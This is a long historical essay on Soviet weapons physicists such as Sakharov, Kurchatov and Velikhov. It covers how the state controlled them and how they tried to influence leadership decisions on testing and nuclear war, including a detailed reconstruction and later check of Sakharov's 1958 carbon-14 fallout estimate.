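# Soviet weapons scientists as policy actors, from Sakharov to Velikhov

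## How the Soviet state used and controlled its weapons scientists

The Soviet Union began serious work on nuclear weapons in 1943 and exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and its first hydrogen bomb in August 1953. The physicists who designed these weapons lived under guard and in unusual comfort, and most of them stayed out of policy. Between the 1950s and 1989, a few tried to change state policy on atmospheric testing, missile defence and secrecy. The best known is Andrei Sakharov (1921–1989), who had the central idea for the 1953 bomb, later objected to testing and became the country's most famous dissident. Yevgeny Velikhov, a younger physicist, never broke with the state. He advised Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, on how to respond to the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s.

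Historians know Soviet weapons science largely through the accounts of people who worked in it. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the early Soviet bomb, warned in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994) that these memoirs suffer from censorship and self-censorship as well as the usual vanity. For example, a 1988 volume of memoirs about Igor Kurchatov, scientific director of the bomb project from 1943 until his death in 1960, never mentions Lavrenty Beria, the secret-police chief who had overall charge of the project.

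### From the Installation to the Politburo

Stalin gave the bomb top priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and made Beria chairman of a Special Committee to build it. *Trinity at Dubna*, by Reed and Kramish, two Americans who attended the project veterans' first reunion in 1996, describes short memoranda from Beria to Stalin that were displayed there. Each contained a summary and, when a decision was needed, a recommended course. The scientists had their own body, an eleven-man Technical Council made up mostly of renowned physicists. Historians at the Wilson Center found that five of the Special Committee's nine members also sat on the council, though Beria and the other senior politicians did not. A few scientists, including Kurchatov, therefore sat with the decision-makers from the start.

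That arrangement depended on Beria, and his colleagues arrested him in June 1953, three months after Stalin's death. A week later they had his subordinates denounce him before the Party's Central Committee. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the new minister for nuclear weapons, accused him of signing the bomb designers' work plan without telling the government. Malyshev's deputy added that Beria had decided alone to test the hydrogen bomb. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, in the same issue of the Cold War International History Project's bulletin, call this last charge absurd, since the test was still six weeks off and Beria's accusers authorised it themselves. The charge still served its purpose, and from then on no single official stood between the bomb programme and the Party leadership.

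The line of command that followed began at the Installation, the closed design centre at Sarov officially named KB-11 and later Arzamas-16. The Installation belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a deliberately dull name for the ministry that ran the nuclear weapons programme. Above the ministry, the Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the defence ministries for the government, and the Defence Department of the Central Committee monitored them for the Party. At the top was the Politburo (called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966), the small group of Party leaders who actually ruled.

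Two documents show officials sending the Soviet leadership weapons proposals with the decisions already drafted. In *Memorandum by V. A. Malyshev, et. al., to the Presidium* (1953), dated 25 November, Malyshev, Vannikov and two other senior officials proposed putting a nuclear warhead on a long-range missile. They estimated that KB-11 and the design bureau of Sergei Korolev, the chief rocket designer, could do it in a year to eighteen months, and asked the Presidium to approve a government decree they had already drafted. The memorandum names the Installation's leading scientists as the people who would do the work, but ministers and officials signed it. In April 1956 Khrunichev, Zhukov and colleagues (1956) did the same for a more powerful warhead, attaching a joint resolution of the Central Committee and the government that lacked only its number and date. Whoever wrote the draft made much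 of the decision, and scientists influenced the leadership by getting their views included in it.

Soviet weapons scientists often influenced technical decisions. Sakharov recalled that the leadership relied on a single report of his to set the weight of the warhead for Korolev's first intercontinental missile, which determined the missile's size. A scientist's estimate could commit a whole industry for years. Scientists had less say over whether to build or use the missile.

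The Academy of Sciences existed alongside this chain. It ran many of the country's leading research institutes and elected its own members for life. Full member, or academician, was the highest rank in Soviet science. The Academy elected Sakharov to it in October 1953, when he was 32, letting him skip the lower rank of corresponding member. The title was useful to a weapons designer because the ministry could neither grant nor revoke it. The Academy also had members whose names foreigners recognised, while the secret designers were unknown abroad. Velikhov founded his Committee of Soviet Scientists at the Academy in 1983.

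### Life behind the wire

Leaving weapons work was harder than joining it. Sakharov turned down two offers in 1946 and 1947, but in 1948 the state assigned his research group to the hydrogen bomb without asking him. When Beria personally proposed in 1949 that he move to the Installation, he could not refuse, and he lived there from March 1950. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist already famous abroad, had more freedom. In a recollection published by TIME, Khrushchev said Kapitsa declined military work because scientists, like artists, want other people to talk about what they do. But Kapitsa sat on the Technical Council and worked on the bomb for some months at the end of 1945, so he left the work rather than refusing it from the start.

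The state paid those who stayed extremely well. According to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, an online biography built around Sakharov's memoirs, he received half a comfortable cottage, an enormous salary and, after the 1953 test, a large cash prize, a car and a country house. The government made the award by secret decree, and outside a small circle nobody knew his name. The town where he worked was surrounded by barbed wire, and prisoners had built its laboratories, roads and houses. Until 1953, Sakharov watched columns of them pass his window every morning, followed by guard dogs.

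Reed and Kramish compare the weapons enterprise to a feudal order, with the security services as clergy, the designers as nobility and everyone else as peasants. The comparison is crude, but there was a real gap between the designers and the people below them. At Mayak, the plutonium plant in the Urals, the chemist Liya Sokhina swept plutonium oxide out of the rafters with a dust broom, without mask or gloves. She remembered typical doses of 100 rad a year, many times what any country now allows. When prisoners' terms ended while they worked at Mayak, the state gave them new, longer ones and sent them to Siberia so that they could not talk about the plant.

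The state also controlled its designers through secrecy. Holloway stresses that the project was so compartmentalized that very few people could see the whole, and a physicist who saw only his own part was in a weak position to argue about the policy it served. Secrecy also kept information from the leadership. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, Gorbachev complained to the Politburo about the nuclear industry that "All is kept secret from the CC" (the Central Committee). Smirnov and Zubok treat his complaint as a pose, since the Party had controlled the industry for thirty years.

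The state also kept its scientists under surveillance. In December 1957 the KGB, the security police, reported on Lev Landau, one of the country's greatest theoretical physicists. The report, which the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) reproduces in English, described his students as a group of Jewish "anti-Soviet nationalist" scholars and recorded his private remarks. One was "I'm an internationalist, but they call me cosmopolitan". "Cosmopolitan" was the Stalinist term of abuse for people, above all Jews, whom the state suspected of disloyalty.

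Sakharov also had more freedom because he did not belong to the Communist Party. In 1948 a security-police general invited him to join, and Sakharov told him he would not, citing the arrests of innocent people and the brutal campaign against better-off peasants. Saying this could have ruined almost anyone else, but the project needed him. Party members had to defend the leadership's decisions once they were made, and expulsion could end a career. Sakharov did not face these constraints, and he held no administrative post. He later described himself as "exempt from Party ideological discipline" and able to look at the system as something of an outsider. The importance of Party membership can be overstated, since Kurchatov was a member and warned the leadership about nuclear war years before Sakharov raised any similar objection. But Kurchatov did so in confidence, and when the leaders suppressed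 his warning, he did not appeal to anyone beyond them.

### Ways to reach the leadership

A scientist who wanted to change a decision had several ways to try. The usual one was to send a memorandum through the minister or straight to the Central Committee. This took little risk or effort, but the leaders could ignore it. Scientists could also object in person at meetings. The Andrei Sakharov Foundation's *56th anniversary of Letter of the Three* recounts that in the early 1950s Sakharov asked Beria why the country was always catching up with Western models and got a blunt answer. In July 1961, during a gathering in the Kremlin, he passed Khrushchev a note opposing new tests. The telephone was for emergencies, and Sakharov called Khrushchev in 1962 to try to stop a test. Leaders could also appoint an expert commission, which gave scientists a formal right to be heard on a question that someone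 else had chosen.

Contact with foreign colleagues gave weapons scientists a way around the hierarchy. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from East and West to discuss nuclear weapons, some of whom had influence with their governments. The Soviet leadership barred Sakharov from the conferences because of his secret work, and he first attended in 1988. Kurchatov had more freedom, and in April 1956 he lectured on fusion power at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, bringing Soviet fusion research out of secrecy.

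The last channel was samizdat, writing that readers copied by hand or typewriter and passed on without official permission. A scientist could hardly use it without losing access to the other channels. The state removed Sakharov from secret work in July 1968, after one of his essays had circulated as samizdat and reached the foreign press. Messages sent through more public channels were harder for the leaders to ignore, but the consequences for the sender were more severe.

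### The physicists' letter of 1952

Long before these men argued about war and peace, they had to protect physics itself. Soviet Marxism claimed authority over natural science, and for almost thirty years critics attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as philosophically "idealist" and out of touch with practice. According to Pechenkin's *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* (2024), physicists and chemists joined philosophers in the campaign. Physicists also had the example of Soviet genetics, which Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's backing, had crushed at a 1948 session of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences.

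In June 1952 the navy's newspaper printed "Against Reactionary Einsteinism in Physics", an article by the philosopher Alexander Maximov. He accused Einstein of actively fighting materialist philosophy. In the last year of Stalin's life, such accusations could easily precede arrests.

Eleven physicists replied in December with a letter to Beria. Three were academicians (Landau, Mikhail Leontovich and Abram Alikhanov) and four were corresponding members (Igor Tamm, Lev Artsimovich, Isaak Kikoin and Anatoly Alexandrov). Igor Golovin, Georgy Flyorov and Mikhail Meshcheryakov held the senior doctorate, and Sakharov, the youngest, had only the junior one. They called Maximov's article ignorant and wrote that relativity and quantum theory "constitute the theoretical basis for electronic and atomic technology". They also argued that the main problems facing Soviet physics, those of elementary particles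 and nuclear forces, could not be solved without relativity. Kurchatov supported them.

The scientists chose well in writing to Beria, who answered to Stalin for the bomb and had as strong an interest as anyone in keeping its designers at work. They told him that his weapons depended on the theories under attack, and did not plead for free inquiry.

The purge did not come, and the biographers at sakharov.space credit the letter. That is plausible but hard to prove, because Stalin died less than three months later and ideological pressure eased generally. Vizgin (1999) makes a broader and stronger argument in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, that physicists used their importance to the bomb to protect their field throughout the 1940s and 1950s and thereby spared physics the fate of biology. On this view, the letter was a late use of an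 argument that had already worked for years.

The history of biology supports him. In October 1955, 297 scientists, including Sakharov and other bomb physicists, asked the Central Committee to stop supporting Lysenko and drew an explicit parallel with the recent attack on physics. The signatories were numerous and prestigious, but the state did not need genetics to build weapons. Khrushchev was furious but punished nobody. Lysenko's influence began to wane, but the fight continued into the 1960s. Physics had escaped its attack much faster, though the bomb was not the only difference between the two cases, since Khrushchev had replaced Stalin by then.

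### The warning of 1954

The physicists' next approach to the leadership went much further because it concerned what the weapons were for. Smirnov and Zubok found evidence in the Central Committee's archive that four senior men of the project drafted an article on nuclear war in March 1954. The four were Kurchatov; Alikhanov, who had directed the first Soviet heavy-water reactor; Kikoin, who ran the separation of uranium isotopes; and A. P. Vinogradov, scientific director at the Urals plant that turned plutonium into metal for bombs. Malyshev, their minister, wrote that he had helped.

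The draft, "The Danger of Atomic War and President Eisenhower's Proposal", was framed as an attack on American policy, but it also argued that nuclear war could end life on Earth. In December 1953 Eisenhower had proposed that the nuclear powers pool fissionable material for peaceful use. The physicists objected that civilian power stations also make plutonium, so the plan would spread the means of making bombs. They then wrote that one hydrogen bomb could destroy all the houses within 10 to 15 kilometres. "Defense against such weapons is practically impossible", and wind and rain would carry the radioactive debris over the whole globe. In a few years the stockpiles would be large enough to make life impossible everywhere, and about a hundred hydrogen bombs would have the same effect. Mankind therefore faced "the termination of all life on Earth". The physicists greatly overestimated the effect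 of a hundred bombs, to judge by the several hundred megatons that states went on to explode in atmospheric tests. Even without that estimate, the draft challenged the Party doctrine that socialism would win any war, because socialism could not win a nuclear war if both sides would perish.

On 1 April Malyshev sent the draft to Khrushchev, who headed the Party, with copies to Prime Minister Georgy Malenkov and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov. Because the real authors' identities were secret, he suggested publishing it under the names of academicians "well known abroad and not related to our field".

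Malenkov had already said something very similar in public. On 12 March 1954 he declared in an election speech that a new world war, given modern weapons, "would mean the end of world civilization". The contemporary report in TIME's *The Cold War* stressed how new this was to Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that another war would destroy only capitalism. Smirnov and Zubok think it probable that Malyshev or Kurchatov had told Malenkov of the draft's contents beforehand, but they have no document to show it. The timing also raises doubts, because the draft mentions two American hydrogen explosions, the second on 27 March, and so was still being written two weeks after the speech. Bravo, an American test in the Pacific on 1 March, could also have prompted Malenkov's words. It yielded 15 megatons, three times what its designers predicted, and news of the evacuations it forced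 broke the day before he spoke.

The leadership made Malenkov retreat from his March remark within weeks. Khrushchev and Molotov criticised him sharply at a Central Committee meeting in April, and by the end of the month he was saying in public that an atomic attack by the West would lead to the "collapse of the capitalist social system". In January 1955 Khrushchev called the March remark "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful", and Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if all must perish. "It would be better to supply everyone with coffins now," Molotov said. Malenkov lost the premiership in February.

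The speech did lasting damage to Malenkov's career, as Siegelbaum writes in *Hydrogen Bomb*, but it was not the only charge against him. According to the CIA study *Caesar 12*, the Party's public attacks in the month before his fall were about the alleged heresy of letting light industry grow as fast as heavy industry. Khrushchev wanted to remove a rival and used whatever charges were available.

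Someone at the top vetoed publication of the draft. Smirnov and Zubok presume that it was Khrushchev, Molotov or both. That spring Molotov put the physicists' case against Eisenhower's plan into the formal Soviet rejection, so the state used the half of the article that suited its diplomacy and suppressed the rest. The article stayed in the files, and Smirnov and Zubok quoted it from the archive copy forty years later.

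Yet Khrushchev soon adopted the view he had condemned. At the Geneva summit of July 1955 his defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, agreed with Eisenhower that hydrogen bombs had made war senseless, and in 1956 the Party dropped its doctrine that world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok conclude that the bomb designers, Kurchatov above all, played a critical part in educating the leaders. Smirnov was himself a former designer at the Installation and wrote from the institute that bears Kurchatov's name, so he was close to the people he credits. The leaders also learned from other sources, such as an exercise Zhukov supervised in September 1954, in which an aircraft dropped a real atomic bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle on the site. The safest reading is that the physicists gave the leaders an early and authoritative account of a danger they were also learning about in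 other ways, and that this account had no visible effect until Khrushchev no longer needed to argue the opposite against Malenkov.

### Deterrence and missile defence

The draft's remark that defence was practically impossible points to mutual deterrence, the idea at the centre of later disputes. Under mutual deterrence, neither side attacks because each knows that the other could still destroy it in reply. *The Strategic Stalemate*, a paper from the age of the jet bomber, already describes such a standoff and its weakness: a surprise attack might destroy the other side's bases before its bombers could leave. Deterrence therefore depends on how much survives a first strike, which is why missile defence alarms the opponent. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one of them, striking first, destroys 900 of the other's. A shield that can stop 100 missiles would have been nearly useless against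 the full force, but it can stop all that remain. The side without a shield must fear that its rival may one day think an attack safe. Its obvious answer is to build more missiles, so a defence can speed up the arms race without making anyone safer. Supporters of missile defence reply that a government ought to protect its people if it can, and that even a thin shield would stop an accidental launch or a small attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the case against missile defence in the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Ronald Reagan reopened the question in a speech on 23 March 1983, which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme that critics nicknamed Star Wars.

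## Sakharov's case against nuclear fallout, 1955 to 1961

Sakharov's first dispute with the Soviet leadership was about nuclear testing, and it grew out of his work at the Installation. The hydrogen bomb of August 1953 used his "layer cake" design, which wraps layers of fusion fuel and uranium around an ordinary atomic charge. It released as much energy as 400,000 tons of TNT, almost thirty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had set off a thermonuclear device nine months earlier, but that was in effect a large laboratory experiment, whereas the Soviet military could have used Sakharov's bomb in a war.

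Early in 1954 Sakharov, Yakov Zeldovich and other theorists arrived at a much more powerful design. In it, X-rays from an atomic explosion compress a separate thermonuclear charge inside the same casing. The second charge can be any size, so the bomb's power has no natural limit. The first test, in Kazakhstan on 22 November 1955, yielded 1.6 megatons (millions of tons of TNT). A dugout 36 kilometres from the explosion collapsed on a group of soldiers, and one suffocated. A ceiling 55 kilometres away fell on a girl and killed her. Sakharov did not hold himself personally responsible for the two deaths, but he later wrote that he could not escape "a feeling of complicity".

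At the designers' banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast. He hoped all their devices would explode as successfully as that day's, but "always over test sites and never over cities". The guests went quiet. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the tests, replied with a dirty joke about an old man who prays before an icon for hardness and guidance. His wife calls from the stove that he need only pray for hardness, since she can do the guiding herself. In the memoirs that sakharov.space quotes, Sakharov compared the effect to the lash of a whip. He took Nedelin to mean that the scientists had made the weapon and would have no say in its use. He wrote that he had known this before, but only in the abstract.

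Nedelin was talking about war, but the state was already carrying out tests, and a physicist could work out their effects on people without the military's permission.

### The radiocarbon calculation

Sakharov began to feel responsible for fallout in 1957. He recalled in an autobiographical essay for *The New York Review of Books* that he had been influenced by public statements from Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and Nobel peace laureate, and Linus Pauling, an American chemist. Fallout was hard to argue against because tests gave each person very little radiation. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov (1958) accepted that at the current rate of testing nobody would receive more than about one roentgen (the unit of dose then in use), compared with a lethal dose of about 600.

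Sakharov's case depended on non-threshold effects, the harm that radiation does if no dose is small enough to be safe. If the risk is strictly proportional to the dose, one roentgen each to a million people causes as much illness as 100 roentgens each to ten thousand, and the harm depends only on the total dose, however it is spread across people or centuries. He expected genetic damage to be proportional to the dose even at the lowest levels, because a single ionisation can permanently change a gene. For cancer, he argued by analogy with chemical carcinogens, whose effects experimenters had found to be cumulative.

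To work out the total, he started with neutrons. When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases about 180 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and, after allowing for the neutron that split it, 1.5 spare neutrons. That makes one neutron for every 120 MeV. For a fusion bomb fuelled with deuterium and lithium-6, Sakharov found that each cycle of the main reactions releases 22 MeV and leaves about 0.2 neutrons, or one for every 110 MeV. Because the two figures are almost the same, a megaton of explosive power releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, whether it comes from fission, fusion or a mixture.

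Nitrogen in the atmosphere absorbs nearly all these neutrons and becomes carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Plants take it up as carbon dioxide, and people absorb it from their food. To calculate the dose, Sakharov had to know how many of the new atoms would decay inside human bodies, which seems to require a full account of how carbon moves between air, oceans and living things over thousands of years.

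Sakharov used natural carbon-14 to estimate how many decays bomb-made carbon-14 would cause. Cosmic rays produce about 2.6 atoms of carbon-14 a second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface, which has an area of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres. In a gram of natural carbon, 0.25 carbon-14 atoms decay each second. In a steady state, that decay rate equals the number of atoms formed worldwide each second multiplied by the average number of decays each atom will ever contribute to the gram. Dividing 0.25 by 2.6 × 5 × 10¹⁸ gives 2 × 10⁻²⁰ decays per gram for each atom formed. Bomb-made atoms behave like natural ones, so the 2.25 × 10²⁶ atoms from a megaton explosion will eventually cause 4.5 million decays in every gram of carbon. Sakharov stated the method's assumption that the Earth's carbon cycle does not change much.

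Each decay deposits about 0.05 MeV in the surrounding tissue, and carbon makes up about 18 per cent of body weight. From these figures, Sakharov calculated a dose of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen per megaton. (The factors he printed multiply to about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the difference is too small to matter here.) This dose is the sum over all the generations that live while the carbon decays, so nobody would receive it in one lifetime.

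The medical part was much less certain. About 2 per cent of children are born with hereditary diseases caused by mutations. Sakharov attributed 5 per cent of mutations to natural radiation, which gives a person about 10 roentgens over a 60-year life. One roentgen should therefore cause 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10, or one case in 10,000 births. He relied here on the geneticist Hermann Muller and on manuscripts by Soviet biologists, whose field Lysenko still had great power over. He put the risk of cancer and leukaemia at one to two cases per 10,000 people per roentgen. As a partial check, he noted that radiologists had extra leukaemia at about half the lower rate. He also counted early death, weakened immunity and the chance that radiation would help viruses and bacteria to mutate. The total was six cases per 10,000 per roentgen, which he halved because the evidence was vague.

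Finally, Sakharov assumed an exposed population of 30 billion, ten or eleven times the number alive when he wrote. Multiplying 30 billion people by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen and by one in 10,000 gives about 2,200 hereditary cases per megaton. Tripling that to cover all the effects together gives 6,600.

### Two totals and a later check

Accounts of Sakharov's paper give different death tolls because they count different isotopes. Historians at the American Institute of Physics, in *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, give 6,600 deaths over 8,000 years, which is Sakharov's figure for carbon-14 alone. The biographers at sakharov.space give up to 10,000 deaths over 5,000 years, which includes deaths from strontium-90 and caesium-137, both produced by splitting uranium. Strontium gives the bones more than ten times the dose per megaton that carbon-14 does, but it affects only the skeleton and decays within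 decades, so it reaches only the 2.5 billion people Sakharov assumed for his own time. He estimated that strontium and caesium together increased the number of cases by half.

The figure of 5,000 years does not appear in the paper. It may be a rounding of carbon-14's half-life, which Sakharov put at 5,570 years. His figure of 8,000 years is the average life of a carbon-14 atom, and more than a third of the atoms last longer. "Deaths" is also imprecise, since his total includes children born with diseases such as haemophilia and diabetes. Sakharov encouraged the confusion by using "cases", "victims" and "losses" interchangeably.

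Sakharov estimated that all tests up to then totaled 50 megatons, which meant about 500,000 victims, and he thought one million possible. His megaton estimate was too low. Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, notes that the real total by the end of 1957 was about 95 megatons. At 10,000 victims per megaton, that gives about 950,000 victims, close to the million Sakharov thought possible.

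Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, has checked the calculation twice. In an appendix to the paper's 1990 reprint, he found that Sakharov had overestimated the total dose about fourfold, mainly because his assumed population of 30 billion now looks far too high, and had underestimated the risk per dose about sixfold, so the errors nearly cancel. Von Hippel's 2022 review used newer reports from the United Nations and the US National Academies and covered all 440 megatons that states exploded in the atmosphere up to 1980.

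| Quantity (carbon-14 only) | Sakharov, 1958 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Dose per megaton | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen | about 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Future population | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Cancer risk per 100 roentgens | 1–2% | 5–20% |
| Hereditary disease per 100 roentgens | 1% | 0.3–0.47% in the first generation |
| Serious illnesses from 440 megatons | 3 million | 1.3–5.2 million |

Sakharov's total has held up better than the reasoning behind it. He started from genetic damage, which he thought the simplest and most certain effect, and treated all other harm as a multiple of it. Researchers have since found no demonstrable hereditary harm among the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, and nearly all the illness now expected is cancer. Only about half of those cancers would be fatal at American survival rates. Sakharov also did not foresee that fossil fuels would add enough ordinary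 carbon to the air to dilute the carbon-14, which reduces the dose by roughly a quarter if the extra carbon stays.

Sakharov's estimate still rests on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose. If there were a safe dose larger than the small amounts the tests add, most of the victims he calculated would disappear. The assumption remains standard in radiation protection, but nobody can confirm it by counting the tests' victims, because the number of cancers from other causes varies by far more than the tests could add. On Sakharov's figures, the tests up to 1958 would at first harm about 40 people a year out of 30 billion.

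### What he concluded from the numbers

Testing had respectable defenders, including Willard Libby, an American chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb. According to EARTH's *Nuclear Fallout*, he dismissed the carbon-14 from tests as insignificant beside what occurs naturally. Others pointed out that cosmic rays give everyone a larger dose than the tests did, or that society accepts deaths from useful things like cars. Sakharov agreed about cosmic rays but did not think the comparison excused testing. Two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate, he wrote, yet nobody calls war normal for that reason. He argued that cars raise living standards and cause accidents only when somebody is careless, and the law can hold that person responsible. Every test explosion causes harm, but nobody can prove that radiation caused a particular death, so the crime goes unpunished,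 and most of the victims have not been born.

Sakharov's total depends on counting people not yet born. If he had counted only the 2.5 billion people alive in the 1950s, his assumptions would have given about four carbon-14 victims per megaton instead of 6,600, because even a 60-year life takes in less than 1 per cent of a dose spread over thousands of years. A reader who gives less weight to people living thousands of years from now could accept all of his physics and still find the tests tolerable. Sakharov gave those people full weight, and thought it took an extreme lack of imagination to "ignore suffering that occurs out of sight".

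### An answer to the "clean bomb"

The state needed no persuading to print Sakharov's argument because it had asked for it. Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, had turned President Eisenhower against a test ban by promising that more tests would produce "virtually clean weapons", almost pure fusion bombs with little fallout. In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov for an article attacking the idea. Sakharov calculated that fusion releases as many neutrons as fission for the same explosive power, so a clean bomb makes as much carbon-14 as a dirty one.

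The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii had made the point before Sakharov, in a December 1957 article in the journal *Atomic Energy* warning that fusion bombs would also release carbon-14 into the air. Sakharov listed the article first among his references and took his strontium and caesium figures from it. His own article appeared in the same journal in June 1958, in an issue that also carried Leipunskii's hostile review of a book Teller had co-written, evidently as part of a campaign by the editors.

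The subject became more politically urgent on 31 March 1958, when Khrushchev announced a test moratorium without a treaty, on condition that the other nuclear powers also stopped. The American and British governments replied that they would talk, but only after finishing the tests they had planned. Kurchatov wanted a popular article from Sakharov as well as the scholarly one, and Khrushchev personally approved it for a state magazine published in several foreign languages for readers abroad. Soviet citizens could not read it. It suited the government to have a scientist explain the harm that American tests were doing while the Soviet Union was not testing.

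Sakharov, whose name was a state secret, first addressed the public through propaganda. Four years earlier Malyshev had wanted to publish the physicists' warning about nuclear war under the names of better-known academicians. Sakharov was allowed to use his own name, but it was unknown abroad, and the article went unnoticed even though the US government was translating *Atomic Energy* into English. Pauling, already a Nobel laureate, published a similar estimate in the American journal *Science* a few months later. He expected 55,000 children to be born with serious defects because of the carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests.

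Sakharov had also gone beyond what Kurchatov ordered. He concluded that "all attempts to legalize nuclear weapons and testing" were irreconcilable with humanity and international law, a judgment that covered Soviet tests, including those of his own bombs.

### The proposals of September 1958

The Soviet moratorium lasted about six months. While the Americans and British continued their tests, Khrushchev ordered the ministry to prepare to resume testing. Sakharov thought such a quick reversal would destroy trust in the Soviet position. He also thought it might delay a test ban for years, which would mean tens or even hundreds of megatons more in atmospheric tests.

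In September 1958 Sakharov took Kurchatov five proposals, which he lists in his memoirs (the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces the page). He proposed that the Soviet Union not test for a year from Khrushchev's announcement, since the Americans and British had said they needed only a year. Designers would rework the devices due for testing so that the military could deploy them untested. The ministry would drop its rule against accepting untested weapons, invest heavily in computers so that calculation could replace some explosions, and develop experiments that imitated parts of a weapon without setting it off.

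Sakharov made these proposals as a weapons designer. In his article he had explained why tests were wrong, and now he was telling the ministry how to manage without them. The Center's presentation compares his proposals with the programmes that the United States later used to maintain its warheads without nuclear tests, including one for supercomputer simulation. The comparison is slightly generous, because computers in 1958 were far too weak to simulate new designs, but he had correctly seen what a country would need if it stopped testing.

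Kurchatov agreed with most of it. Sakharov thought he was the only person with any chance of influencing Khrushchev, who was on holiday in the Crimea. Kurchatov was ill and needed his doctors' permission to travel, but he flew to Yalta and put the proposals to Khrushchev, who turned them down. Sakharov never learned the details of the conversation, but he heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and did not trust Kurchatov again in the year and a half before Kurchatov died.

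Soviet tests resumed on 30 September, so Kurchatov's appeal came at most a few weeks before the first explosion, when preparations must have been far advanced. Sakharov later admitted that the new tests were "a great success and important from a technical point of view", which weakens his claim that designers could do without them, at least in the short run. He was also only partly right about the diplomacy. All three powers stopped testing in November, after completing their programmes, so the resumption had not ruined the talks. But no ban followed for almost five years, and by von Hippel's figures the nuclear states together exploded 314 megatons between 1958 and 1962, so Sakharov's warning of hundreds of megatons was accurate.

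### The Kremlin, 10 July 1961

The three powers kept to the informal halt through 1959 and 1960, though France began testing in 1960. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them, without asking for their opinion, that the Soviet Union would soon resume testing. Sakharov understood that the tests were meant to support Khrushchev's new policy on Germany. Khrushchev was trying to force the Western powers to accept a new status for West Berlin.

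In the note he passed up during the meeting, Sakharov objected that new tests would damage the negotiations on a test ban and on disarmament. He later gave two versions of the note. In one he also warned that the tests would help the United States improve its weapons, and in the other that they would start a new round of the arms race in long-range missiles and missile defences. Neither version mentions fallout. He had evidently judged that Khrushchev would be more receptive to arguments about Soviet interests than to an estimate of future victims. The American Institute of Physics describes him as the only scientist there who objected openly.

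Khrushchev put the note in his breast pocket and invited everyone to dinner, where he spoke about it for half an hour or more, calmly at first and then shouting. He said Sakharov was a good scientist but had moved beyond science into politics. "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists." He said the country had to act from a position of strength because its opponents understood no other language, although it could not say so aloud. He added that he would be a "jellyfish" and not head of the government if he listened to people like Sakharov. Both accounts of the speech are Sakharov's own and date from years later, but they agree on its substance.

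Khrushchev answered only part of the note. He justified testing by saying that the other side respected force, but he did not explain why the talks would survive or whether American designers would gain more from a new round of tests than Soviet ones. The rest of his speech was about who had the right to raise such questions.

### Whether Khrushchev weighed the argument

The Soviet minutes of two conversations with foreigners show more of Khrushchev's thinking. On 26 July, sixteen days after the dinner, he received John McCloy, President Kennedy's adviser on disarmament. In the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), Khrushchev says that Soviet scientists have proposed a 100-megaton bomb and need test explosions for it. He adds that he told them the Americans might start testing first "and thereby help us". He does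 not mention that he had already decided to resume testing. Many designers did want to test, however, and Sakharov was only one voice among the designers. McCloy replied that American scientists always demanded explosions too.

On 7 September Khrushchev defended the new tests to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, who asked whether they would make the air dangerously radioactive. According to the minutes, in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), Khrushchev claimed that scientists expected no more contamination than from ordinary nuclear explosions. Most of Sakharov's colleagues did consider tests practically safe. But Khrushchev also said that he shared Nehru's fears about contamination, and that the Soviet Union did not need a clean atmosphere if America, Britain and France were preparing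 to attack it. He compared them to an executioner who nurses a condemned man back to health to cut off his head. Anyone who worried about the health effects of tests, he said, should agree to general disarmament.

Khrushchev had better arguments against a test ban. It would leave existing stockpiles alone and let every state go on making bombs, while the public, reassured by the treaty, stopped worrying. France was testing regardless. The Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than its rivals, and he regarded Western plans for inspection as espionage. These are serious objections to a test ban as a way of preventing war, but they do not affect Sakharov's point that each explosion harms people whether or not a war follows. Khrushchev also blamed Kennedy, who had ordered new American tests the day before, for leaving him no choice, although he had already announced his own decision in July.

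The evidence suggests that Khrushchev rejected the case against fallout in 1961 without examining its merits. He had approved the argument for publication in 1958, when it embarrassed the Americans. In 1961 he conceded the danger to Nehru but put military strength first. Sakharov's technical alternatives could not help either. In 1958 he could offer calculation as a substitute for explosions because the ministry wanted to know whether its weapons worked, but in 1961 Khrushchev also wanted to frighten the West, which required real explosions.

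A joking remark by Khrushchev to Nehru suggests that scientists could sometimes stop a test. Khrushchev said that five years earlier the government had given up plans to test powerful bombs because scientists warned that the blast might crack windows in Norway. If the story is true, the leadership cared more about broken windows in a neighbouring country than about cancers nobody could trace to fallout. The scientists in the story were also giving technical advice while the decision was still open.

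### The fifty-megaton bomb

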